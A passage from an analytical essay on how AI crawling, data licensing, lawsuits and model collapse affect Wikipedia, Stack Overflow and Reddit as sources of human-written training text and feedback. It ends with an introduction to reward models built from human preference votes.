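Many crawlers request the live pages anyway. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), who work at the Wikimedia Foundation, explain in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* why this is expensive for the Foundation. Its regional data centres keep copies of recently requested articles, so most human readers get a stored copy from nearby. Crawlers also request obscure pages that nobody has opened recently, and those requests have to go to a core data centre. Bots made up about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, a bot's page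 view was roughly three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's.

Crawlers also use up spare capacity. When former president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article got 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, and network traffic doubled. Some of Wikimedia's internet connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. People caused that surge, but Wikimedia had less spare capacity to absorb it because the bandwidth used for images and video had grown by 50% since January, mostly to serve scrapers.

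An editor called HaeB, commenting on the article by Mueller and colleagues, blamed the Foundation for part of the problem. HaeB pointed out that Wikimedia Commons, the image and video library, had offered no public dump of its files for over a decade. A developer who wanted the images had no considerate way to get them. The Foundation's updated robot policy asked crawlers to download media at no more than 25 megabits per second. If the 144 million files average 4 megabytes each, which is a guess, a complete copy would take nearly six years at that speed. The difficulty of copying the files also affects volunteers who fall out with the Foundation, because they are supposed to be able to copy the whole project and run it elsewhere.

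Mueller replied that AI companies prefer one scraping tool that works on every site, and that they also scrape text the dumps already contain. A media dump would therefore help careful users but probably wouldn't stop careless ones from scraping.

### What Wikimedia can charge for

Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service, sells a faster and more reliable connection to the same text. Customers can request the latest version of an article, download a whole language edition from a file updated every hour, or receive edits as they happen. The service's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026), published for the site's birthday on 15 January, named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time. Google and five smaller organisations were already on the list, which did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

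The service earned $8.3 million in the 2024–25 financial year, up from $3.4 million a year earlier, according to Wikimedia Enterprise. That was 4.0% of the Foundation's revenue. The money came from at most 13 customers, a count that includes companies on trials and others that paid in kind. The service has since become profitable.

The open licence limits what Wikimedia Enterprise can charge, because the Wikimedia Foundation can't offer a customer exclusive rights or withhold permission from a company that refuses to pay. A customer could also republish the hourly file. Enterprise can charge roughly what a company would spend to collect and clean the text itself, plus something for reliability and goodwill.

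The Foundation's legal position also rules out charging for permission to train. On 29 October 2026 it asked to file a brief in the copyright case that includes *The New York Times*' suit against OpenAI. It argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). If so, developers don't need the licence for training, and its conditions don't apply. The Foundation argues that retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches a page and builds an answer from it, probably isn't fair use, so the chatbot would have to credit Wikipedia and follow the share-alike terms. By early November the judge had not decided whether to accept the brief.

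Being credited in AI answers may help Wikipedia more than a training fee would, because readers who see the source might visit the site and eventually edit it.

### Stack Overflow's deals and the people who objected

Stack Overflow's text is also under an open licence, but the company still sold access to it in 2024. It announced deals with Google in February and OpenAI in May, both built on a paid data feed called OverflowAPI, and didn't disclose the price of either. The buyers got an organised, current feed from a cooperative supplier, which is easier to manage than a scraped copy. OpenAI also agreed to credit Stack Overflow in ChatGPT.

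Some contributors tried to withdraw their answers after the OpenAI announcement. *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* (Tom's Hardware, 2024) describes a programmer who couldn't delete popular answers, so replaced them with a protest message. Moderators restored the originals and suspended the account for a week.

The protest could not have kept the answers out of a model, because Stack Overflow stores earlier versions of each post, old dumps also contain the answers, and the licence is irrevocable. The moderators had a fair reason to restore the text, since a defaced answer mainly hurts programmers who need it. But contributors had written those answers for a public archive and learned from a press release that the company was selling access to it.

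The company's current licensing revenue is unclear. In January 2026, Sherwood News put its total annual revenue at about $115 million, but that includes revenue from its question-and-answer software for businesses. The feed is presumably harder to sell as an update service now that people post so few new questions, and anyone with an old dump already has most of the archive.

### Reddit's income from licensing

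Reddit can sell permission to use its users' posts, as well as convenient access to them, because the posts aren't under an open licence. It signed a deal with Google in early 2024, which Reuters reported was worth about $60 million a year. It signed another with OpenAI that May on undisclosed terms. Before its stock market listing, Reddit valued the licensing contracts it had signed by January 2024 at $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years.

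Although large, these sums are a small part of Reddit's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, the company made $847 million from advertising and $48 million in other revenue, Rijo reports. Reddit includes data licensing in other revenue without giving a separate figure, so licensing brought in at most 5.4% of the total. Other revenue grew by 35% over the year, while advertising grew by 54%.

Licensing could also reduce Reddit's advertising revenue if AI answers built on its posts keep people from visiting. A 5.7% drop would cancel out the whole $48 million. Reddit has warned that its daily users could fall by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter because search engines are sending fewer people. Revenue should fall less than the number of users, since people who log in and use the app account for more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience. Nobody has shown how much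 of the lost traffic is due to the licensed text.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

Most sites that want to keep crawlers out begin with robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers should avoid which pages. It works only if the crawler's operator obeys it. A site can also refuse requests from particular network addresses or from visitors that behave like software. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. Blocking is harder to get around than robots.txt, but it doesn't protect text that someone can copy from a search engine, an archive or another website.

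*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, measured how quickly these restrictions spread, using the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training collections. In one of these, C4, restrictions introduced in a single year put at least 5% of all tokens off limits to AI crawlers under robots.txt, and at least 28% of those from the most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

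The gap between 5% and 45% arises partly because many sites' terms prohibit what their robots.txt files allow. Crawlers can read robots.txt automatically, but not legal prose, so developers who try to comply may still break the terms. The study measured sites' stated restrictions, which crawlers may not have followed.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), a newer count limited to news, found that 60% of reputable news sites asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, up from 23% in September 2023. The share among misinformation sites was 9%. These are shares of websites, so they can't extend the C4 trend, which is measured in tokens. They do suggest that a developer who respects every request ends up with a worse selection of news than one who ignores them all.

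Reddit's block on unlicensed crawlers has affected search engines as well as AI developers. Reddit introduced the block in mid-2024, and 404 Media found that Google was soon the only major search engine showing recent Reddit posts.

### Limiting bulk downloads

From 2009 Stack Overflow published its archive as a regular dump, which the Internet Archive hosted for anyone to download. The company quietly stopped the dumps in spring 2023 and brought them back in June after contributors noticed. In July 2024 it moved them to its own site. To download one, people now have to log in and agree that they want the file for projects that don't include training a language model. Anyone who passes the file on for language model training can lose access to future dumps.

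The login is a weak barrier to a company that wants the data, because the open licence still applies to the posts and volunteers soon began uploading copies to the Internet Archive again. It mostly inconveniences people who follow instructions, such as university researchers who need to share the exact dataset behind a paper.

Reddit's 2023 restrictions had much more effect because the company controlled the only official source of its data. It began charging heavy users of its API, which other software uses to read the site, $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Apollo, a popular independent app, made about 7 billion requests a month and would have owed about $20 million a year. Apollo closed, and thousands of subreddits temporarily shut in protest. Reddit also cut off Pushshift, an archive of posts that many academic studies had relied on, and later restored access only for moderators.

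Wikimedia has also limited its APIs, but it offers more ways to exceed the limits. Jonathan Tweed, a product manager at the Foundation, told developers who need higher limits that they can ask their wiki's community for bot status, consider running their tools on Wikimedia's servers, pay for Enterprise or contact the Foundation. Volunteers who maintain a useful tool can therefore get more access without paying.

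### Going to court

A site that sues can win damages or a court order to stop, but it must be able to identify the company, and winning usually takes years. Reddit has two main cases under way, based on different legal theories.

Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company's bots scraped posts to train Claude. Its five claims, which include breach of contract and trespass, all rest on California law rather than copyright (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copying and that federal copyright law therefore displaced the state claims.

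The judge disagreed and in March 2026 sent the case back to the San Francisco court where it began. Reddit's posts are the kind of work copyright covers, but a state claim survives if it protects something different in kind, such as a contractual limit on how visitors may enter and use a site.

This helps Reddit because fair use is a defence to copyright claims but not to claims for breach of contract. Reddit also doesn't have to own the posts to bring a contract claim. The order settled only which court will hear the case. It says that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but it relies on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits by September. Anthropic's lawyer described the contract theory as "an allegation of a bargain".

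In the second suit, Reddit says that SerpApi, a scraping company, took Reddit posts from Google's search results on behalf of Perplexity, an AI search company. Reddit relies on a law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. On 31 July 2026, a Manhattan judge let most of the case proceed, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*.

Earlier that month another federal court had dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi. It ruled that scraping public search results doesn't circumvent copyright protection just because the search engine blocks scrapers (Southern, 2026, *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*). Google filed an amended complaint in August that added its content licensing terms. Both rulings came at an early stage and neither court binds the other, so the law on copying a site's text from a search engine's results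 is unsettled.

Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects that Reddit has no copyright in its users' posts and that SerpApi was scraping Google, not Reddit. He also worries that access fees aimed at AI companies lock everyone else out. The first objection is stronger here than in the Anthropic case, where Reddit is enforcing its own terms.

### Who benefits from the payments

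Supporters of licensing say AI companies should help pay for what they use. Jimmy Wales told AFP that they should "pay their fair share" because millions of requests cost real money (*Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Digital Journal, 2026). The argument is a good one for Wikimedia to make, because donors don't have to cover the cost of AI companies' traffic if the companies do.

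Payment matters less to Wikimedia's survival than that argument may suggest. Enterprise brings in only a small part of its budget, and the Foundation isn't short of money. *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes readers questioning the latest donation appeal because of those reserves, while the Foundation pointed to the cost of infrastructure, security and automated traffic.

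*Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) argues that the deals come close to enclosure, the fencing off of a shared resource for private gain, and that no value flows back from the models. That goes too far for Wikipedia, where the text is still free to everyone and the fees help run the servers. The paper also says the Foundation began pursuing deals only after Wales appealed to AI companies in November 2025, but Enterprise was already earning millions by then. Its argument about dependence is more persuasive. It proposes capping the share of the budget that any one company or industry can supply, which would be easy to adopt while Enterprise as a whole brings in 4%.

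The deals may have sustained Stack Overflow financially, but they didn't stop its community from declining, and the number of questions fell faster after it signed them. Reddit made a profit of $283 million in its latest quarter, so it hardly needs the money to keep running.

None of the three organisations shares its licensing revenue with the people who wrote the text. Split equally, Reddit's $48 million for the quarter would come to 37 cents per daily user. Wikimedia Enterprise's annual revenue would give the 30,000 or so regular editors of English Wikipedia about $277 each, with nothing left for other editions. Spending the money on moderation tools or reviewers' time would probably do more good. Khattar and Kostakis similarly suggest reserving some of Wikimedia's income for smaller language editions and contributor support.

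The loss of access is the stronger objection, at least to Reddit's approach. A graduate student or a new search engine can't afford $60 million a year, as Google can. The largest developers also collected much of the older text while it was free, so the restrictions hurt newcomers most. Wikimedia avoids most of this problem by charging for faster access while leaving the text free. Reddit could similarly give researchers a free year-old copy, which would be of little use to a company that wants current posts.

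## Judging the effect on human-written training text

AI threatens the supply of human-written training text in two ways. First, people paste model output into Wikipedia or Reddit, so a developer who downloads the site gets a mixture of human and AI text. Second, people ask a chatbot instead of posting a question, so there is no human text to download. A good filter could solve much of the first problem but not the second.

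The effect also depends on whether a developer needs old text or new text. Suppose a site holds 20 million useful posts and normally gains a million a year. If posting stops, a developer who downloads the archive a year later gets only 4.8% fewer posts than expected, but gets none of the posts people would have written about that year's software, laws or events. Stack Overflow is close to this situation. It has more than 24 million old questions and gets about a thousand new ones a month.

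### How a model loses variety by learning from itself

Model collapse is easiest to understand with a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose we draw *n* numbers from a normal distribution with variance *σ*². We fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. Then we discard the numbers, draw *n* new ones from the fitted distribution, and repeat.

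The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean sits in the middle of the numbers drawn, so it is closer to them than the true mean usually is. The fitted variance therefore tends to come out slightly too small. Its expected value is 1 − 1/*n* times the variance of the previous curve, and after *k* rounds the expected variance is

*σ*²(1 − 1/*n*)^*k*.

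With *n* = 100, each round removes an average of 1% of the remaining variance, so on average about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 rounds. A few runs that keep much more pull that average up, and the typical run keeps only about 13%.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. The average variance across runs then stays at its original level, but in a typical run the variance still falls to about 36% of that level after 100 rounds. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, so a curve that has lost half its variance must double it to recover. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that with this corrected method and any fixed sample size, the variance eventually goes to zero.

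Variance shrinks more slowly when each round uses a larger sample. After 100 rounds of maximum-likelihood fitting, the expected variance is 99% of the original with 10,000 numbers per round, but only 0.6% with 20.

Language models lose rare material in a similar way. If one document in 1,000 mentions a particular fact, a sample of 2,000 documents will miss it about 14% of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact has no evidence of it, and neither does any later model trained only on that model's output. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare material early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data. Imperfect models also add errors, for example when a single bell curve has to fit data with two peaks.

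A web-scale collection contains an enormous number of pages, but perhaps only three about a particular village. Facts that appear on so few pages are the most at risk, and volunteers on community sites often write them down when nobody else does.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Shumailov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2. The model then read each passage of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations.

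Later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well, and some of their output was absurd. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round of training, and performance fell only slightly.

A little original data helps a lot in the bell curve example. If 10 of the 100 numbers in each round come from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its starting value instead of shrinking toward zero. Those 10 numbers restore some of the lost variance in every round.

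The method used to generate the text also made the collapse worse. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation, while chatbots usually choose each token partly at random. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compared several ways of choosing tokens on the same Wikipedia collection. The table shows perplexity on real text, where lower is better. Top-*k* sampling here means choosing at random among the 50 most likely tokens.

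| Model and writing method | Trained on human text | After nine rounds on AI text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, beam search | 29.3 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2, random sampling | 29.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-2, top-*k* sampling | 29.3 | 48.4 |
| SmolLM2, beam search | 13.4 | 88.9 |
| SmolLM2, random sampling | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| SmolLM2, top-*k* sampling | 13.4 | 19.0 |

SmolLM2, the newer and larger of the two, got only about 10% worse with random sampling, even though it was never trained on the human-written continuations again. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

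These experiments all replaced the old data with new output, except where the researchers kept some of it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep all the data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The error rose with every round when they replaced the previous dataset with each model's output, but it stayed level or fell when they added the output to the existing data, even though the original stories made up a shrinking share of the total.

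They also proved a version of this for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round replaces the data, every refit adds about as much error as the first, so the total after *n* rounds is about *n* times the original. If the data accumulate, the new batch in round *i* is only one of *i* equal batches. Its noise gets a weight of 1/*i* and adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. The total is then at most

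1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = *π*²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original error, however many rounds follow.

Part of this benefit could come from having more data. To check this, the paper also considers discarding the old data but generating a larger synthetic dataset each round. The error then grows slowly but without limit, roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …

| Error relative to the first model | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
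|---|---|---|
| Replace the data | 10 | 100 |
| Replace it with ever larger synthetic sets | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Keep all the data | 1.55 | 1.63 |

One weakness of the language results is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data were already AI-generated and had little variety to lose. The same researchers' test on photographs of faces is less reassuring. Keeping all the data greatly slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the generated faces lost minor details such as glasses. Rare features can still disappear even when the average error is limited.

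Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares the model with one trained on the same amount of natural data, and counts a significantly larger error as collapse. A model whose error levels off at 1.6 times the original could therefore count as collapsed under the second definition but not the first. The comparison with natural data is more relevant to developers deciding whether to pay for human text.

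### Which conditions resemble real training

Developers keep old text when they train new models. For example, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, scientific and reasoning material, and synthetic data. Its developers kept much of the data mix from their previous model unchanged, replaced the web and code collections with more recent versions, and generated new synthetic text with stronger models. This is much closer to accumulation than to the experiments in which each model is trained only on the previous model's output.

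The web as a whole also mixes human and AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI text in August 2026. If half of a training collection came from that month and the other half from before ChatGPT, about 12% of its pages would contain AI text. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested mixtures with up to 50% synthetic data and found that models trained with 10% to 20% kept their performance over one to three rounds. That is encouraging, but several generations of models have come out since 2022, and AI text is still spreading.

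Studies of training on a mix of real and synthetic data don't all agree. Much of the recent theory concerns diffusion models, which usually generate images. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the output stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports that keeping enough real data is critical. But *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which even a small proportion of synthetic data significantly reduced performance, and others in which synthetic data did no harm or helped. No single safe percentage seems to apply to every model and kind of data.

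AI text on the web differs from the output in these experiments in two useful ways. It comes from many models and prompts, and people choose which replies to post. A programmer who tries three suggestions and publishes the one that works adds information the model didn't have, unlike a spammer who publishes all three.

The most realistic early test used actual web pages. For *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's large open training collection, researchers trained 192 models with 1.8 billion parameters each, two for every Common Crawl snapshot they used. Phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "rich tapestry", became much more common in snapshots after early 2023. Models trained on the latest snapshots still did well on standard tests, so the AI text at least didn't cause drastic harm.

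This is good evidence against a sudden collapse from a single round of contamination. It is weaker evidence against slow losses, because standard tests cover widely known material and wouldn't detect the loss of an obscure fact. The snapshots also end in 2024, when the web had much less AI text than it has now. Hugging Face cautioned that the result might not hold for much larger training runs.

Total collapse therefore looks unlikely for the major languages, as long as developers keep their older text collections. A gradual loss of rare facts and unusual ways of writing is more plausible, and hardly anyone is measuring it.

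### Using only text from before ChatGPT

The simplest way to avoid AI text is to use nothing written after late 2022. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses this approach for a reference collection of about 600 billion tokens from 14 sources, including Reddit posts and comments up to December 2022. The researchers applied the date limit where they could, but it wasn't feasible for every source.

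Dates are unusually reliable on community sites. Wikipedia stores every version of an article, so a developer can take each article as it stood on 29 November 2022. Stack Exchange also keeps earlier versions of its posts. The date printed on an ordinary web page is weak evidence of when its text was written, because the owner may have rewritten it since. A copy in an old Common Crawl snapshot is much better evidence.

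A date limit doesn't require a detector and can't wrongly exclude older text whose style resembles a chatbot's. It still leaves plenty of text, since most of the snapshots behind FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens predate ChatGPT. But a model trained only on such text would have no information about a programming library released in 2025, and the limit excludes more each year. A date limit works best for protecting a clean reserve that developers mix with newer material.

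### Filtering with a detector

A detector lets developers keep recent human text, but it misses some AI text and wrongly removes some human text. In an illustrative set of 1,000 recent English pages, 328 contain AI text, in line with the estimate by Visokay and colleagues. Pangram's open model catches about 72.5% of AI text and wrongly flags about 4.5% of English human pages, so it would remove 238 AI pages and 30 human ones. About 12% of the remaining pages would still contain AI text, down from 33%.

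The same filter removes much less AI text in other languages. If 17% of pages contain AI text and the detector catches 36.3% of them, AI text still appears in 11.5% of the remaining pages, even if the filter never removes a human page. The human text it does remove won't be a random sample, because this detector made far more mistakes on bilingual pages. A developer could therefore discard text by the writers whose language is hardest to replace.

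Drayson and colleagues found a gentler approach. They didn't delete flagged texts, but made them less likely to be chosen for training. If a detector gives text *i* a probability *qᵢ* of being AI-written, its weight is proportional to

(1 − *qᵢ*)^*b*,

where a larger *b* favours likely human texts more strongly. Their detector was right about 86% of the time on unfamiliar kinds of text.

With equal amounts of human and AI text, the method prevented the collapse that occurred when training on all the text. Perplexity after nine rounds was 4% to 26% lower for GPT-2 and 1% to 3% lower for SmolLM2, depending on how the AI text was generated. Training on the weighted mixture also worked better than training on the human text alone. Some of that advantage may come from the larger number of examples the method drew, but the result suggests that removing every AI text isn't the right goal. The experiment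 involved fine-tuning small existing models, so nobody knows how well the method would work in a full pretraining run.

Developers will probably filter training text with small detectors that are less accurate than the best commercial ones, because small detectors cost far less to run. Desai and colleagues reported a price of $376 per 1,000 documents for Pangram 4.1. At that price, checking 15 billion pages would cost about $5.6 billion. Hugging Face used about 6,000 hours of processor time to run a small classifier over all of FineWeb, which developers can easily afford.

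Most other remedies have a practical problem too. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that they assume a developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the text or already has labels. Usually none of these is true of a developer who downloads posts from a forum.

### Moderation as a filter

Community moderation could supply some of those missing labels. An editor who checks a paragraph against its source tests whether the content is right, which a detector can't do. *SynthSentry* cites work showing that synthetic data can keep improving a model when a reliable check is available. A verified AI-written paragraph may therefore be better training material than a careless human one.

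This is a reason to collect Wikipedia text after editors have had time to review it. An article downloaded within an hour of publication has had almost no checking, while one that has lasted six months has at least been open to correction. But an obscure article may have lasted only because nobody read it.

No public experiment seems to have directly tested whether cleaner community text produces better models. Researchers could test this by training identical models on two versions of Wikipedia of equal length, one with the passages that editors later removed as AI-generated and one without them. Page histories would supply much of the material.

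Such a test might well show no difference in overall performance. If new articles add AI text to 0.4% of English Wikipedia in a year, and Wikipedia makes up 3% of the training mix as it did for GPT-3, the addition comes to about 0.01% of the mix. The test would need questions specifically about the subjects of the affected articles.

There is better evidence that selection matters in general. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with each year's public methods on each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better model designs.

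The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collections draw on the whole web and use trained classifiers to pick useful pages. A training run of the size Patel and Han studied normally needs around 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so its small size probably doesn't explain the difference. Reddit's votes were a good filter for 2019, but later methods selected text that was much more useful, at least for the mostly multiple-choice tests they used.

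Selection can also remove too much. Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu by keeping only the pages that a classifier rated as educational. This discarded 92% of FineWeb, and models trained on the rest scored better on Hugging Face's tests. A stricter threshold raised scores on knowledge and reasoning but significantly lowered them on two tests of everyday common sense. Informal conversation is easy to mistake for low-quality text, and a filter that favours textbook prose would remove much of what Reddit contributes.

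Patel and Han suspect that strict filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost anything. If they are right, a frontier developer may gain little from a slightly cleaner Wikipedia, while someone training a small model, or a model for a small language, may gain a lot.

### Languages with very little text

Small-language Wikipedias come closest to the conditions that make collapse a serious danger. Greenlandic, for example, has fewer than 60,000 speakers. In 2025 the main administrator of its Wikipedia asked Wikimedia to close the site because people who didn't know the language had written most of the articles, often with machine translation. Wikimedia's language committee agreed to the closure.

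Suppose a developer can find 10 million words in a language, 2 million of them from Wikipedia. If half of the Wikipedia text is faulty machine translation, those million faulty words make up 10% of the model's text in that language. A million words would be far less than 0.01% of the English in a training collection. In the bell-curve example, the first language corresponds to a small *n* and English to an enormous one.

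A translation model can also learn invented words from the faulty articles. Articles created with that model can then repeat the errors, and the next model learns from those articles. English Wikipedia has thousands of fluent readers who could correct such errors, but a small edition may have only one or two, and a contributor who can't read the language can't notice them.

The usual remedies are also weaker here. There isn't much text from before 2022 to use instead, and some of it is machine-translated. The multilingual benchmark that Visokay and colleagues used to test detectors covers only nine languages. Their low overall figure for non-English pages doesn't show that small languages are unaffected, because a language with a few thousand pages hardly changes it.

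Developers collect text from many languages automatically. A.X K2, for instance, used FineWeb2, a multilingual web collection, to broaden its coverage. For a small language, paying a few fluent speakers to select 500 sound articles would probably help more than another detector. Deleting the faulty articles, as the Greenlandic Wikipedia's administrator wanted, also helps, although older copies remain in archives that developers may still use.

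### Replacing text that nobody wrote

A good Stack Overflow question describes an unexpected error that someone got while using a piece of software, and the circumstances in which it happened. The answer explains what went wrong, and comments may add that the fix stopped working in a later version. For software released since people largely stopped asking questions on the site, much of this information isn't public.

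Models are probably worse at newer software with few public questions, but the effect is hard to measure because a library released in 2025 also has fewer tutorials, less example code and less time in training collections than one from 2015. A fair test would compare libraries with similar amounts of documentation and code but different numbers of public questions, and would test each model with and without access to the documentation. No published study seems to have done this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

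Official documentation is the easiest substitute. It is public, usually accurate and written by people who know the software, and a coding agent can read it while working. But it mostly describes how the software should behave. It can't list every odd combination of versions and settings users run into, which users' questions were good at documenting.

Code repositories show how people use a library, and AI developers already train heavily on them. They often include bug reports and the changes that fixed the bugs, which preserve some of the same information as a question and answer. But public repositories leave out code that companies keep private, and models now write more of the code in them.

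Questions that people used to post on Stack Overflow now go into private chat logs. Shumailov and colleagues predicted that records of people's interactions with language models would become increasingly valuable. A log can show the error message, the suggested fix and the user's complaint that it didn't work. Often the log ends with the suggestion, because a satisfied user closes the window without reporting that it worked. Only the company running the chatbot has the logs, and its privacy terms limit how it can use them. Universities and smaller developers lose access to nearly all the questions that are no longer posted publicly, while that company may lose very little.

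Developers can also have a model write problems and solutions, and keep only those that pass a check. The check can be strong for programming, because an agent can install a new library, try its functions, record the errors and test its own fixes. This process produces knowledge that no person had written down. A passing test doesn't guarantee that the code is secure or sensible, but it is a better check than most forum answers received.

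Few subjects besides programming can be tested automatically. No program can test an account of daily life in a small town, a reader's reaction to a novel or a patient's description of a side effect. Synthetic text on those subjects can only rearrange what people have already reported. The loss of new human-written text is therefore probably less harmful in programming, where it is largest, than a similar loss would be in Reddit's advice and hobby communities, which haven't emptied so far.

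### The forecast that text would run out

Concern about the supply of text predates most of this decline. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to be training on datasets of about that size between 2026 and 2032.

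These forecasts were about when developers would use all the available text, but models may keep improving after that. Developers can reuse text, select it more carefully, train larger models on it or add synthetic data. Patel and Han refer to frontier models learning from hundreds of trillions of tokens. If that is accurate, developers may already be near the estimated limit, yet pretraining has continued to improve.

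The best public evidence is a set of measurements that OpenAI released on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's base models, before any later training, predict text they haven't seen. It uses log-perplexity, the logarithm of the perplexity that some AI detectors use. Lower values mean better predictions.

The text in this case came from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year, then by about 14% a year.

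Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later stages of training. The curve's sharp improvement since late 2025 shows that pretraining hadn't reached its limit, though the earlier results could have been mistaken for a sign of a data shortage. This improvement came after Stack Overflow had lost nearly all its new questions. Anthropic's models have also kept improving on this kind of measure, according to the company's own curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

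The sevenfold acceleration may be partly temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed improvements all at once, which seems quite plausible. The two fitted lines imply an average fall of a little under 0.05 a year over the whole period, about twice the earlier rate. Mowshowitz adds that there was little test text and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models.

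The curve also doesn't show what caused the improvement. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same results plotted against the computing power used in training. Without that plot, the effects of more computing power, better methods and better data all look the same. A model could improve quickly and still learn less than it would have with another million good human answers.

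Developers also have better substitutes for human-written text in code than in any other subject, so progress on code is a poor guide to progress on the other things communities write. If AI wrote some of OpenAI's test code, later models might predict it better for that reason alone. Scores on newly written human text would be more informative, particularly for local history, personal advice and small languages, where a loss of variety would show up first.

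## Judging the effect on human feedback for alignment

Pretraining teaches a model to continue any kind of text, including text that is rude, wrong or dangerous. Alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as people intend, mostly comes later and needs people's judgments of which responses are better. Votes, accepted answers and reverts are such judgments, and communities produce fewer of them when fewer people post. The effect on alignment depends on how much developers still use these judgments and how good the replacements are.

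### From votes to a reward model

A developer first trains a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score. It learns from preference data, usually pairs of responses to the same prompt. The usual way to connect scores with preferences is the Bradley–Terry model. If A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

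This probability is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so a score of 7 can't be interpreted without another score to compare it with.

For each pair, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the option people chose. If the model scores A two points higher than B, the penalty is 0.13 if people preferred A and 2.13 if they preferred B. In the second case, training pushes the scores towards the opposite order.

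The developer then has the language model write several responses to each prompt, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its original version. If voters favour long answers, the reward model will probably give them higher scores, and the language model will learn to write them.

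### Why posting time matters

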